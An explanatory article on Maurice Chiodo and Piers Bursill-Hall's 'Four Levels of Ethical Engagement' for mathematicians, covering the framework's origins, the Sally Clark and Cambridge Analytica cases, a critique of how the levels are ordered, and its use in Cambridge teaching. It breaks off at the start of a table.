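# The "Four Levels of Ethical Engagement" for mathematicians, by Maurice Chiodo and Piers Bursill-Hall

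## What is the framework, and why did its authors think mathematicians needed it?

The "Four Levels of Ethical Engagement" is a framework for describing how mathematicians respond to the ethical side of their work. Maurice Chiodo and Piers Bursill-Hall of the University of Cambridge set it out in a 2018 discussion paper. Mathematicians at Level 0 believe that there is no ethics in mathematics. Those at Level 1 realise that mathematics raises ethical issues, and those at Level 2 speak out to other mathematicians. At Level 3, they take a seat at the "tables of power", where managers, officials and politicians decide how to use mathematics. At Level 4, they call out the bad mathematics of others.

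The four levels deal with what Chiodo and Clifton (2019) call "extrinsic" ethical issues, meaning the effects of mathematics and mathematicians on the rest of society. Their paper, *The Importance of Ethics in Mathematics*, also focuses on these. It sets aside "intrinsic" issues, such as plagiarism and publishing, as important but familiar. Those are internal to the profession, and several mathematical societies already have codes of conduct that mostly cover them.

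### From a careers-day talk to a discussion paper

The framework grew out of a lecture course. Chiodo is a research mathematician who now works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Bursill-Hall lectured on the history of mathematics at Cambridge for over 40 years. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, the written notes of the course, Chiodo (2026) traces his unease back to his undergraduate days. He used the equation for nuclear diffusion to calculate the minimum radius of a bomb, and found it strange that the teaching included no discussion of what such knowledge could lead to.

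In October 2015 Chiodo was a new postdoctoral researcher in the Cambridge mathematics faculty, teaching the theory of computation to third-year students. One of his lectures fell on the day of a careers event, and after it he spoke for nine minutes about how powerful mathematicians' tools are, who they might give them to, and how employers press staff to act against their own judgement. The students applauded. Some wrote to say that they had never before heard a member of the faculty discuss ethics seriously, although he had not used the word. Colleagues asked him about the talk the following week, describing it as 25 minutes long.

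Chiodo then suggested a seminar series to the faculty, but almost no one was interested. He found one person who liked the idea, and gave the first lecture on 22 April 2016. Bursill-Hall worked with him on the content from 2016 to 2019 and, according to Chiodo, helped shape all the early ideas. Students founded the Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Society after the first lectures.

In April 2018, Chiodo, Bursill-Hall and their students organised the first Ethics in Mathematics conference, which Buell and Piercey (2019) describe in *Ethics in Mathematics*. Legal scholars and computer scientists attended as well as mathematicians. In *The case for embedding the study of ethics in mathematics*, a statement written for the meeting, Chiodo and Bursill-Hall say that nearly everyone they knew of in the field was a "singleton", working alone among colleagues who were indifferent or openly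 hostile. They wanted to turn these people into a community. They also set up the Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Project with help from a university teaching fund, as they explained in *The Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Project launch* (2019). The four-levels paper was the first in the project's series of discussion papers.

A short public version, *Mathematicians and Ethical Engagement* (Chiodo and Müller, 2018), followed in November 2018 in *SIAM News*, the newspaper of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. Chiodo's co-author, Dennis Müller, was a mature student of mathematics at Cambridge who had been contributing to the lectures since 2017. They write that the levels came out of "observation and case studies" during more than two years of teaching. Müller (2022) is more specific in *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics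 Ethics Education*, where he writes that Chiodo and Bursill-Hall took as a challenge the possibility that a mathematician would answer "no" to the question "Is there ethics in mathematics?", and built the system up from that answer. That would explain why the four-level scheme starts at zero.

### The case for training specific to mathematicians

Chiodo and Bursill-Hall open the 2018 paper by saying nobody questions that doctors and lawyers need some ethical training. They assert that the same is true of mathematicians, but admit that many mathematicians do not accept this. Kossak (2025), a retired logician and critic of the framework, quotes this passage and many others from the paper in *Is there Ethics in Mathematics?* The comparison doesn't establish much by itself, because a sceptic can reply that a theorem has no patient or client. In several articles, Chiodo and his co-authors support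 the claim with reasons based on what happens when people use mathematics.

Chiodo and Müller point to the wide reach of mathematics, which is behind smartphones, air travel, climate models and finance, and hold that no other science has quite the same authority. People therefore tend to believe conclusions presented with mathematics. Chiodo and Clifton add a qualification: "2 + 3 = 5" is certainly true, but it means nothing about the world until someone applies it, and the people who do so are mathematically trained. An application can therefore seem as certain as the abstract statement when it isn't.

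This argument is stronger now than it would have been a century ago. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall (2019) say in *Teaching Ethics in Mathematics* that decades or even centuries used to pass before a new theorem was applied, and that other people, mainly physicists and engineers, applied it. Now the delay in finance, surveillance or automated decision-making can be months or weeks. They also say that most Western mathematics students received a solid training in philosophy until the middle of the 20th century, but that students since then have not.

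Chiodo and Clifton argue that mathematics can do harm because it is useful. Someone who hands over a knife explains the danger, and mathematics has far more uses. Their main example is the collateralised debt obligation, a financial product at the centre of the 2007–08 crisis. Mathematicians pooled large numbers of mortgages and other loans and divided the pool into new products that, on paper, carried less overall risk than the original loans. The pricing model assumed that extreme losses on different loans would not occur together. But two mortgaged houses may be on the same street, and when house prices fell, the losses did occur together. Write-downs totalled $700 billion from 2007 to 2008. Deriving the model took advanced mathematics, but people could trade on it with only an undergraduate's understanding, so many of its users may not have known where it would fail. Chiodo and Clifton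 accept that the crisis had complex causes, and claim only that mathematical work played a vital part.

Chiodo and Clifton use a hypothetical case to answer the possible objection that none of this concerns pure mathematics. Suppose a number theorist finds a fast way to factorise large numbers, which would break RSA, an encryption method that protects much of internet commerce. When Chiodo and Clifton put this to many mathematicians, a typical answer was to post the algorithm online at once. One respondent, pressed on the consequences, said that the fault would lie with the people who used RSA. The case shows that an ethical question can arise in a field as abstract as number theory, but it does not show that one arises in every field. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall acknowledge in their advice to teachers that examples can establish only that some ethical issues exist. To argue that they arise in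 every field, they rely on more general considerations: regulation is weak, mathematical training encourages people to strip away whatever is not mathematical, and somebody with interests of their own is always paying for the work.

Chiodo and Bursill-Hall criticize the answer "it's not the mathematics, it's what people do with it" in the 2018 paper. In a passage that Kossak quotes, they compare it to the argument of arms makers who say "Guns don't kill people; people kill people" and conclude that they bear no responsibility for the deaths. The comparison assumes that the maker of a tool shares responsibility for its foreseeable uses. In the Primer, Chiodo supports that view with the case of two psychologists who designed interrogation techniques for the CIA. Former detainees sued them, although the two had not directly interrogated the surviving plaintiffs. In 2017 a judge allowed the case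 to go to trial, and the parties settled the next month. The case shows that designers can end up in court, but because it was settled, no court decided whether the psychologists were liable.

Another way to pass on responsibility is to say that one was only following orders. Chiodo and Müller call this the Nuremberg defence and say that society has long agreed it is no excuse. Chiodo explains in the later notes that the law is a little less absolute. At the Nuremberg trials, orders from a superior could reduce a punishment but could not absolve anyone. The Rome Statute of 1998, which established the International Criminal Court, accepts the defence only if the person was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. These rules deal with war crimes and other atrocities, so for most mathematical work the parallel is moral, not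 legal.

Mathematicians in particular have to catch the problem because other people often cannot see it. Chiodo and Müller write that judges struggle to understand sentencing algorithms, and that electoral commissions barely grasped the methods behind the targeted advertising of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy. Only mathematicians can begin to explain what such mathematics means and how far to trust it, so that judges and regulators can then act. Chiodo and Clifton make the same point about management and the law. A manager cannot redo all of a team's work, and understanding declines with each step away from the person who did the calculation. The law permits a good deal that is immoral, and legislation comes late. Drafting of the EU's data protection regulation began in 2011, but the regulation took effect only in 2018.

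Chiodo and Müller list lawyers, medics, biologists, engineers, physicists and computer scientists as people who learn the ethics of their own subject because they will face its problems at work. In their statement for the 2018 conference, Chiodo and Bursill-Hall said that, as far as they knew, no university offered mathematicians a broad training of this kind. Some parts of mathematics have more provision for this than the discipline as a whole. Chiodo notes in the Primer that actuaries organised themselves as a profession nearly two centuries ago, with compulsory continuing education and enforceable codes, and that British statisticians have an accreditation scheme.

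Chiodo and Müller challenge even academics who regard their own research as free of ethical content by asking what their students do after they graduate. Chiodo later estimated, from a Royal Society study of British doctoral graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, that under 1% of mathematics undergraduates spend their whole careers in academia. The figure is approximate because the study did not separate mathematics from the other subjects, but it need not be exact to support the conclusion that most students will work in industry at some point.

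The last step in the argument is that mathematicians "cannot leave these issues to professional ethicists and philosophers", as Chiodo and Bursill-Hall write in the closing passage of their 2018 paper, which Kossak quotes. One reason is that an ethicist who doesn't know the mathematics may miss the technical detail on which the harm depends. The other is that Chiodo and Bursill-Hall expect most mathematicians not to follow the discourse of philosophers, which they call "infinitely more sophisticated" than anything they could offer themselves. They advise teachers to consult philosophers and ethicists when designing a course, but think a mathematician should teach it.

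### The typical mathematician, as the authors see him or her

Training is all the more pressing because, in Chiodo and Bursill-Hall's view, the mathematical community teaches its members to disregard ethics. In a passage reproduced by Kossak, they write that most mathematicians "are implicitly taught to be, and think at, this level", meaning Level 0. Mathematicians at Level 0 deny that doing mathematics raises ethical issues, and when consequences do follow, they hold someone else responsible. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall distinguish two attitudes that the community encourages: "Platonism", in which mathematics is beyond ethics altogether, and "exceptionalism", in which the consequences exist but are not a mathematician's problem.

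Chiodo and Clifton write that most of the mathematicians they have met would baulk at the thought of acting unethically, but do not recognise that mathematical work can have unethical effects. In *Mathematicians acting amorally*, a talk for the Chaos Computer Club, Chiodo more bluntly called them "totally oblivious". His evidence comes from the classroom. In *Ethics in Mathematics*, a blog post for the Mathematical Association of America, he recalls asking students to find the best route for an undersea oil pipe and then mentioning that there might be a coral reef in the way. They replied that in that case it was not a mathematics question. He also writes that a "staggering" number of students told him that ethics was up to management.

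Chiodo explains in the Primer how students could pick up an attitude from their exercises that no syllabus contains. A one-term module may set 100 exercises or more, and a student takes eight to ten modules a year, so a three-year degree comes to about 3,000. A master's year and the last years of school add perhaps another 2,000. Nearly all of these problems come without context and with exactly the information needed to solve them. After 5,000 of them, he suggests, a person may have learned to solve whatever is put in front of them and never to ask why. Habits that help in abstract mathematics can also cause problems outside it. Precision can become inflexibility, and skill at picking out the relevant facts can become a habit of discarding ones that matter.

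Chiodo illustrates the point with the English longbow archers at Agincourt in 1415, who had trained since youth to hit targets hundreds of metres away. When Henry V ordered the killing of the French prisoners, the knights balked because their code forbade it, but the archers had no such code and obeyed. Chiodo acknowledges that other factors, such as social class, probably contributed. The story is an analogy and the exercise count estimates exposure, so neither measures how a mathematics degree affects a student's moral outlook.

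In the 2018 paper, Chiodo and Bursill-Hall also describe mathematicians as a self-selected group, many of them publicity-shy and uncomfortable with controversy, who may be "vicious, harsh, and ruthless" about mathematics over email but are ill at ease in a committee room or on a public platform. They call mathematicians notoriously unwilling or unable to explain their work to outsiders. They concede that this is a generalisation but consider it reasonable. This description matters to the framework because Levels 2 to 4 involve speaking out, sitting on committees and criticising others in public, all of which such a person would avoid.

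According to Kossak, most of the paper's 25 pages address why mathematicians are like this. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall ask sociologists, anthropologists and psychologists to investigate the psychological traits of individual mathematicians and the "'tribal' behaviour" of their community, and consider this their most important conclusion for further study. They write that only social scientists have the training for this, but would have to get over their fear of mathematicians and the mathematicians' "notoriously superior attitudes" towards their disciplines. Four years later, Müller still found few qualitative studies of research mathematicians and their understanding of ethics, and called for urgent research into the apparently common belief that mathematics has none.

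## What does each level ask, and what does the order measure?

### Level 0: the mathematics is neutral, or someone else is responsible

Level 0 in the Primer covers the same two attitudes as in the 2018 paper: that mathematics has no ethics, or that its consequences are someone else's responsibility. Chiodo adds that mathematicians at this level do not see themselves as the human link between abstract truth and its physical effects. He also says that the harms would not occur without them, which is more plausible for mathematicians as a group than for any one of them, since an employer can often find another. Level 0 requires no action or sacrifice from the mathematician. Chiodo and Müller leave it out of the SIAM News article, which begins at the first level.

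### Level 1: looking at one's own work

Mathematicians at Level 1 accept that any of their work may have ethical consequences, and they adjust it accordingly. Chiodo and Müller give the example of a construction project, where a mathematician might consider environmental impact as well as time and money. In the Primer, Chiodo suggests asking where a dataset came from, whether it was collected legally and ethically, and whether it represents the situation the model is supposed to describe. Mathematicians at this level also ask who is paying for the work and what the funder wants. Academics think about which employers they recommend to students, and may refuse on moral grounds to write a reference.

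Even these modest steps can lead to conflict at work, dismissal or, in extreme cases, exclusion from a whole industry. Chiodo therefore expects people at Level 1 to prepare for this. Otherwise they may be "forked", a chess term for an attack on two pieces at once, and have to give up either their values or their career.

The most drastic action at Level 1 is whistle-blowing. Chiodo's examples include Edward Snowden and William Binney, who exposed surveillance by American intelligence agencies. The SIAM News article mentions nothing as drastic under Level 1. In the Primer, the level ranges from asking a question about a dataset to whistle-blowing, which can end a career, because both concern work the person is involved in.

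### Level 2: speaking to other mathematicians

Chiodo argues that Level 2 is needed because most mathematicians will not work out the ethical issues for themselves, so someone has to tell them, and this is seldom anyone's job. A mathematician might raise a concern with a colleague, a manager might put safety and ethics on a meeting agenda, and a lecturer might explain what people do with a theorem. Others try to reach people they would not otherwise meet by setting up a course, writing articles or forming a group, such as the student society at Cambridge or the Just Mathematics Collective, which brought mathematicians together around social justice. Chiodo and Müller offer their own article as an example of Level 2.

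At Level 2, a mathematician mainly gives up time. Chiodo describes this level as a journey to other mathematicians, which may be no longer than a walk down the corridor. They may not be interested, as he found when he first proposed a seminar series to his faculty.

### Level 3: joining the people who decide

Technical staff have limited influence over what mathematics they are asked to do, how others interpret it and where they use it. At Level 3, mathematicians try to gain more influence by working with the people who make those decisions, or by becoming one of them. They may join a leadership committee at work or advise a regulator. Chiodo's most prominent example is Cédric Villani, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, who ran for public office in France. In these roles, the mathematician's task is to explain what the mathematics can and cannot do, so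 that leaders do not trust it too much or use it where it does not belong.

This can be hard for mathematicians. A senator may ask what an algorithm is, or want a solution that will appeal to the public, and the discussion may be aggressive and political. Chiodo and Müller point out that engineers and computer scientists learn as undergraduates to handle such settings, while mathematicians seldom do.

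They also note that many mathematicians in industry end up in these positions unexpectedly, as their careers advance. A promotion is not a sign of ethical engagement, and someone can sit on a committee for years without questioning anything. In his talk slides, *Normalising ethical reasoning for mathematicians*, Chiodo (2023) split the level in a way that deals with this: Level 3a was taking a seat at the table, and Level 3b was challenging those already there. The Primer does not split the level. Its list of levels uses the phrase "Engaging with the tables of power", which could cover both, but the heading of the detailed description is still about taking a seat. Villani's candidacy is an example of 3a, as Chiodo does not say what Villani challenged.

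### Level 4: the bad mathematics of others

At Level 4, mathematicians look for mathematics that has gone wrong elsewhere and tell the public about it. Chiodo calls this "mathematical hunting". In the SIAM News article, he and Müller distinguish two kinds of bad mathematics. One is claiming results that are not true. The other is when trained mathematicians use mathematics inappropriately, by giving it too much authority or directing it in ways that harm and exploit people.

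The Primer divides Level 4 by who is at fault. Level 4a means calling out people who misuse mathematics they don't fully grasp, and Level 4b the mathematically trained. This division overlaps with Chiodo's but is not the same. For example, a trained statistician can make a false claim, and a manager with no mathematical training can use a correct formula to exploit customers. Neither case fits neatly into Chiodo's 4a or 4b.

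#### Level 4a: the Sally Clark trial

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost two baby sons, Christopher in December 1996 and Harry in January 1998. In November 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering both. At the trial a paediatrician, Professor Roy Meadow, gave evidence about the chance of two cot deaths, also called sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), in a family like hers. A government-funded study had estimated the risk of one such death at 1 in 8,543 for families with none of three risk factors, which concerned the mother's age, smoking and the lack of a wage earner. Meadow multiplied the figure by itself:

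1/8,543 × 1/8,543 = 1/72,982,849, or about 1 in 73 million.

He told the jury that this would happen by chance about once in a hundred years, given some 700,000 births a year in England, Wales and Scotland. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner of the Grand National horse race four years running.

The multiplication is valid only if the two deaths are independent. The chance of two events both happening is the chance of the first times the chance of the second *given that the first has happened*. Horse races in different years may be close to independent, but brothers share genes and a home. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) said in a statement on the case that unknown genetic or environmental factors might make a second death in the same family much more likely. If one cot death made a second ten times as likely (an invented figure), the result would be 1 in 7.3 million. The study's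 text included a warning that its figures did not allow for other factors that run in families, but the jury saw only the table.

Even a correct figure would have given only the chance that a family chosen in advance would suffer two cot deaths, not the chance that Clark was innocent once two of her babies had died. As the Society explained, the jury needed to compare how likely the deaths were under each competing explanation, and two murders are also very rare. Suppose that two cot deaths really occurred in 1 family in 73 million, and two murders in 1 in 146 million (again an invented figure). With no other evidence or possible explanation, cot death would then be twice as likely as murder. Treating the small number as the chance of innocence is called the prosecutor's fallacy. According to *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023), two later analyses, by Dawid (2002) and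 Hill (2004), both favoured cot death over murder.

Chiodo writes in the Primer that the Society called out the flaws, "leading to her eventual release". But the Court of Appeal released her in *R v Clark* (2003) mainly because the pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results showing bacteria in Harry's cerebrospinal fluid, which is normally sterile. One expert thought Harry had most likely died of an infection. Another disagreed, but the jury had heard none of this evidence, so the conviction for Harry's murder was unsafe. Without it, the conviction for Christopher's murder could not stand either. The judges called these reasons "sufficient in themselves" to decide the appeal. They heard only brief argument about the statistics, but thought that, if fully argued, the statistics would probably have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal.

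The order of events also counts against Chiodo's version. At the trial, Professor Berry, a defence witness and an editor of the study, had already objected to squaring the figure. At the first appeal, in October 2000, the court agreed that 1 in 73 million was "merely a distraction" in deciding whether the deaths were natural, but upheld the convictions because it thought the other evidence overwhelming. The Society issued its statement a year later. Exposing the error had therefore not been enough to free Clark, and Berry, who objected to it in front of the jury, testified as a medical expert, not as a mathematician.

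The case is still a good example of Level 4a, because the Society and some individuals went out of their way to correct a harmful error by a non-specialist. Times Higher Education's *Acquittal was just a chance in 73 million* describes how one of them, an academic named Hill, heard the figure on the news, contacted Clark's husband and wrote a paper about the case. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Dealing with uncertainty in medical murder cases* (2022), the Society set up a working group on statistics and the law after the Clark case, whose successor was still producing reports two decades later.

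#### Level 4b: Cambridge Analytica

Level 4a concerns mathematics that fails to do what it is supposed to do. Chiodo considers Level 4b fundamentally more difficult, because the mathematics may be advanced and numerically correct and still harm society. His example of someone working at this level is Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician who helped journalists understand how Cambridge Analytica used personal data to target political advertising.

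Other sources support this account of Dehaye's role, although some are close to him. *Paul-Olivier Dehaye*, a page on the wiki of his organisation PersonalData.IO, credits him with research for many articles on the scandal and with helping David Carroll, a professor who had asked for the data that the company held on him. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, ordered the related company SCL Elections to deal properly with Carroll's request, as the ICO reported in its *Investigation into data analytics for political purposes update*. SCL Elections was later fined £18,000 after the ICO prosecuted it for failing to comply with an enforcement notice. Dehaye's contribution was therefore partly legal. A biography for the re:publica conference describes him as experimenting systematically with his data protection rights.

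It is less clear that the mathematics worked as intended. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that the company built its models mainly with "off the shelf" tools, and that the company's own staff were worried about some of its leaders' public statements about their influence. If the leaders exaggerated, part of the bad mathematics was an untrue claim, the first of the two kinds in the SIAM News article. Misusing people's data was harmful whether or not the advertising changed any votes. But the case does not show that correct and powerful mathematics manipulated an election, and Chiodo's use of the case depends on something close to that claim.

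#### Why so few people do it

Chiodo writes that mathematicians rarely act at Level 4, except to point out errors in research papers. The Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Society likewise calls this "fairly new and uncharted territory", but neither gives a count. In 2018 Chiodo and Müller were a little more hopeful, and mentioned mathematicians who were already questioning decision-making algorithms and the potential harms of artificial intelligence.

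Chiodo gives two reasons for the rarity. Most mathematicians do not know whom to tell or what to say, because their training does not cover it and the discipline as a whole has no accreditation system or ethics board that could receive a complaint. There is also no career reward, because months spent addressing a company's misuse of mathematics are unlikely to produce a research paper or a promotion. The Clark case fits the first explanation well, because statisticians have a professional body, and it intervened.

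### Is Level 4 higher than Level 1?

Some people who have worked with the numbered levels do not read them as a ladder. Kossak takes the levels in the 2018 paper to be "not hierarchical", apart from Level 0 at the bottom. Rycroft-Smith, Müller and colleagues (2022), including Chiodo, describe them as "neither discrete nor linear exactly" in *A useful ethics framework for mathematics teachers*, which adapts the framework for teachers and adds a Level −1 for people who obstruct the subject. Chiodo and Müller had already called the scheme "artificial and simplistic" in the SIAM News article.

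In *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education*, Müller nevertheless describes Level 4 as the highest level of ethical awareness, and he connects the order to what mathematicians mean by "good" and "bad" mathematics. He uses the mathematician Terence Tao's list of 21 qualities, such as strong results, good exposition and good taste. Any one of them is enough to make mathematics good, and almost all are internal to mathematics. If "bad" just means "not good", a piece of mathematics is bad only when it has none of the 21 qualities, which is hardly ever true of correct advanced mathematics.

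Müller's example is a fast method for factorising large integers, the same problem that Chiodo and Clifton used. Such a method would give deep insight into numbers, so it would be good mathematics by Tao's list, however much it damaged digital security. If someone called it bad, meaning harmful, a mathematician might think they meant wrong or trivial. Müller would therefore separate the two senses and call mathematics good if it had at least one of the mathematical qualities and none of the ethical faults on a second list.

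This helps explain why Level 4b is difficult, but it does not explain the whole order. In the Clark case the mathematics was bad in both senses, so there was no such misunderstanding to overcome. A mathematician at Level 2 who tells a colleague that a correct result is harmful faces the same vocabulary problem as one at Level 4.

In the Primer, Chiodo instead orders the levels by how far an action takes mathematicians from their own mathematical work. He writes that they are not a ranking of "ethical goodness". At Level 0 mathematicians do not move "even 1mm" from their work. At Level 1 they step back a little to consider its effects, and at Level 2 they leave their work for a while to talk to others. At Level 3 they may spend more time arguing for mathematics than doing it. Level 4 takes them furthest away, and for the longest time. They can also move from one level to another without passing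 through those in between.

Kossak places himself at Level 0 because he does not believe that mathematics has ethical issues of its own, yet he says he has "sat at some tables of small power". If that counts as Level 3, a person can be at two levels at once, because Levels 0 and 1 are partly about belief and the others are about activity.

Distance works well enough for the ordinary examples, but judging by two harder cases, Chiodo seems to use the word in two ways. A whistle-blower who exposes her employer risks prison and may never work as a mathematician again. In that sense she has gone much further from her mathematics than a professor who spends one afternoon a month on a government committee, yet she is at Level 1 and he is at Level 3. These levels make sense if distance means how far the *problem* is from one's own work, since she is objecting to something she was part of. But Chiodo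 defines it as how far the *action* takes the person from their mathematics.

Dehaye and Christopher Wylie, a former research director at Cambridge Analytica's parent company, are a similar pair from the Cambridge Analytica affair. They gave evidence alongside each other to a House of Commons committee in March 2018. According to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Wylie had worked with journalists for a year and signed a confidentiality undertaking that exposed him to a lawsuit. If the framework applied to Wylie, he would be at Level 1 as an insider and Dehaye at Level 4 as an outsider, even though both were helping to expose the same company. The difference in level would not show which of them took the greater risk or did more good.

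The other hard case is a cryptographer who discovers that colleagues elsewhere have deliberately weakened an encryption standard, and tells the press. She is calling out the bad mathematics of other mathematicians, as the title of Level 4 describes, and she has the years of specialist training that Chiodo considers necessary for 4b. But the standard is in her own field, and in the Primer Level 4 concerns mathematics "outside of any domain or realm they are directly involved in", which excludes her if read strictly. Level 2 does not fit either, because she is addressing the public. The SIAM News article has wording that fits her better, in which the bad mathematics is "possibly in unrelated organisations" and so may also be close to her own work. Under the stricter wording, the people best able to recognise harmful mathematics in a technical field would often be too close to it to count as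 Level 4.

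## How is the framework used in teaching?

Chiodo teaches the four levels in the last lecture of an optional course for mathematics students at Cambridge. By then the students have spent seven weeks on whether and why mathematics raises ethical issues, because many of them have never come across the idea.

### The Cambridge course

The course has eight lectures, one for each week of a Cambridge term. According to the Primer, Chiodo gave an earlier version in 2016 and 2017, and the present one every autumn from 2018 to 2025 with few changes. Each lecture lasts 60 to 90 minutes, and discussion brings the session to about two hours. There is no exam, homework or credit. The student society hosts the course, so the faculty has no say in the content, but the course is also not part of any degree. Attendance is voluntary, which matters when judging how well the teaching works.

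Chiodo wants students to identify ethical issues and decide for themselves how to resolve them. This is a more modest aim than making people act well, which Kossak doubts a course can do. Chiodo teaches no ethical theory, partly because advanced material might put off people who are new to the subject. He compares this to teaching doctors the trapezoidal rule, a simple way to estimate the area under a curve, before any multi-dimensional calculus. *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education* quotes Paul Ernest, a philosopher of mathematics education, who thinks the organisers are "probably right" to leave theory out for undergraduates.

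The lectures are ordered like a mathematical argument. Lecture 1 uses short exercises to show students that they can learn the subject. Lectures 2 to 4 use case studies from finance, cryptography and algorithms to show that *there exist* ethical issues in mathematics. In Lectures 5 to 7, on the law, the mathematical community and the workplace, Chiodo argues that these issues arise *for all* mathematics. Lecture 8 is about what to do.

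Chiodo and Bursill-Hall found that students regularly responded to the case studies by deciding to avoid those areas, assuming they would be safe elsewhere. Chiodo still starts with the cases, because students find them easier than theory and need time to accept that a subject they love can do harm. He and Bursill-Hall call their argument that ethics applies to all of mathematics a "proof for ethics", but it isn't a mathematical proof. It gives reason to think ethical problems are likely across mathematics, but doesn't show that every theorem raises one.

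The last lecture grew out of a question that students asked in 2016. They accepted that there was ethics in mathematics, and wanted to know what guidelines and tools could help them act on it. Chiodo had to tell them that there was no algorithm for this, and that nobody had made tools specifically for mathematical work. He and his colleagues spent about ten years producing some, and Lecture 8 summarises four:

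- the four levels;
- a paper on whether mathematicians need a Hippocratic oath;
- a manifesto with ten "pillars", which are groups of questions to ask during a project; and
- a triangle for plotting how much a person cares about mathematical knowledge, the mathematical community, and society and the planet.

The pillars help students check a particular piece of work, while the levels also show them what they could do beyond it. The outline in the Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Society's *Introduction to Ethics in Mathematics* (2025) titles the session "The world is on fire—now what?" and describes Levels 2 to 4 without numbering them.

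### Two exercises from the first lecture

Chiodo takes the oil-pipe exercise from the mathematician Bonnie Shulman. An oil rig stands at sea and a refinery on a straight shoreline, and students have to describe how they would find the optimal route for a pipe between them. If pipe costs more under water than on land, the cheapest route usually runs diagonally to the shore and then along it. Suppose that the rig is 10 km out, the refinery is 20 km along the coast, and a kilometre of pipe costs 2 units at sea and 1 unit on land (invented figures). If the pipe comes ashore *x* km along the coast, the total cost is

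2√(100 + *x*²) + (20 − *x*),

which is lowest when *x* is about 5.8, at 37.3 units. Now suppose that a coral reef lies on this route, and that a pipe coming ashore at 10 km would miss it. That pipe would cost 38.3 units, or 2.6% more. Calculus gives the price of the detour, but someone has to decide whether the reef is worth it, and nobody will face that decision without first asking what is on the sea bed.

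Chiodo deliberately leaves out some of the distances and costs. Students almost always ask for these, but seldom ask about the surroundings until he prompts them. Some have raced each other to the answer unprompted, and explained that "mathematics is a competition". When he returns to the exercise in Lecture 6, he points out that he never called it a mathematics problem. The setting probably explains part of the students' behaviour, since anyone who sees a diagram with distances in a mathematics lecture will expect a calculus question, and this makes the exercise weaker evidence of how they would plan a real pipe.

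The other exercise uses a model of an infectious disease. With a mortality rate of 3/5, the model predicts that 4/5 of the population will survive in the long run. If a new drug cuts the mortality rate to 2/5, only 3/5 will survive, presumably because patients who live longer infect more people. Chiodo asks students whether they would give the drug to a sick parent, and then what they would do as head of the National Health Service. The drug helps the patient who takes it but, according to the model, increases deaths overall, so a correct calculation is not enough to decide what to do.

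Before these exercises, Chiodo asks the class, "What does 'Ethics in Mathematics' mean to you?" Typical answers are "Nothing" and "Mathematics can't hurt anyone". He asks again afterwards and hears answers such as "Showing restraint" and "What is the right question to be answering?" He describes a "dramatic improvement" over roughly 20 minutes.

This is a teacher's impression of his own class, with no control group or follow-up, so it cannot show that the change lasted or affected anyone's work. The answers come from students who speak up, just after two exercises that point towards better answers. Some students give thoughtful answers the first time, such as "Mathematics can give false objectivity", so not everyone starts at Level 0.

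Two participants, Yasmine and Siewert, describe the 2023/24 course, which continued into a second term, in *Our Experience and Learnings from the Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Course*. Students of mathematics, policy, law and philosophy spent over 15 hours planning an AI system to set bus routes and timetables for a city like Canterbury. They worked through the ten pillars, not the levels, and did almost no mathematics before the fifth pillar. They realised that none of them had driven a bus or knew what using one was like for a visually impaired person. The account gives a good idea of what the teaching made people notice, but both writers later published a paper with Chiodo, so they are neither typical students nor independent witnesses.

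### What a course needs around it

In their 2019 article on teaching, Chiodo and Bursill-Hall argue that teaching ethics to mathematics students requires a standalone course, ethical questions in the ordinary exercises of other courses, and colleagues who do not dismiss the subject. They suggest that the exercises could have at least as much effect as the course. Students learn mathematics mainly by solving problems, and if ethical questions appear only in a separate course, students may treat them as separate from mathematics.

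Chiodo, Müller and Shah (2025), in *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics*, provide such exercises for most first-year courses and some second-year ones. In an exercise on logic, a boss asks for something that may be unethical and adds, "If you don't do it, then someone else will." Students translate this into symbols. If *x* is the student and P(*y*) means "*y* will do it", the boss is claiming that

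¬P(*x*) ⇒ ∃*y* (*y* ≠ *x* and P(*y*)).

The negation is "You won't do it, and nobody else will." This is possible, so the boss's claim holds only if somebody is bound to do the task. The solution compares this to ten people drawing from a bag with one red sock and nine blue ones. If each person takes a sock, someone must get the red one, but if some refuse, it may stay in the bag. At work, the chance of a replacement depends on how many people are able and willing to do the task, which the student cannot work out from logic alone.

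Another exercise uses calculus to find the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, for a population whose incomes follow an exponential distribution. The answer is 1/2 whatever the average income, so a poor population and a rich one can have the same score. Students then have to consider what the index leaves out. Chiodo and colleagues recommend spending five or ten minutes on ethics at several points during a course, instead of a single hour.

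The teacher has little control over the third condition. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall warn that a remark such as "Oh, don't worry about question 4; it's one of those ethics questions" can damage the teaching, because students quickly pick up the attitude. They advise getting the head of department's support and starting with one or two lunchtime seminars so that colleagues can get used to the idea. The Cambridge course by itself meets only the first condition.

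In his 2023 talk slides, Chiodo extended the list to five, adding tools for spotting ethical problems and an understanding that ethics is "not a binary state". The levels help students see this last point, because those who already take care over their own work learn that they can also reach out to others.

### The version for schoolteachers

Rycroft-Smith and colleagues want this teaching to start at school. In their experience, students who learned at school that mathematics has no ethics engage less with the subject at university, and lecturers find it very hard to undo the lesson. They also show that school mathematics already contains ethical choices. The Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme, for example, used averages of annual income to decide who had been overpaid benefits, although the law based eligibility on fortnightly income. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for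 half the year and nothing for the rest. Her average is $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have had an income in the months when she had none and was entitled to claim. The arithmetic is correct, but the scheme should not have used an average to judge her eligibility.

Their framework describes what teachers do and what pupils experience at each level. Level −1 is new for both mathematicians and teachers.

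| Level | Mathematicians | Teachers | Example from school | What pupils experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
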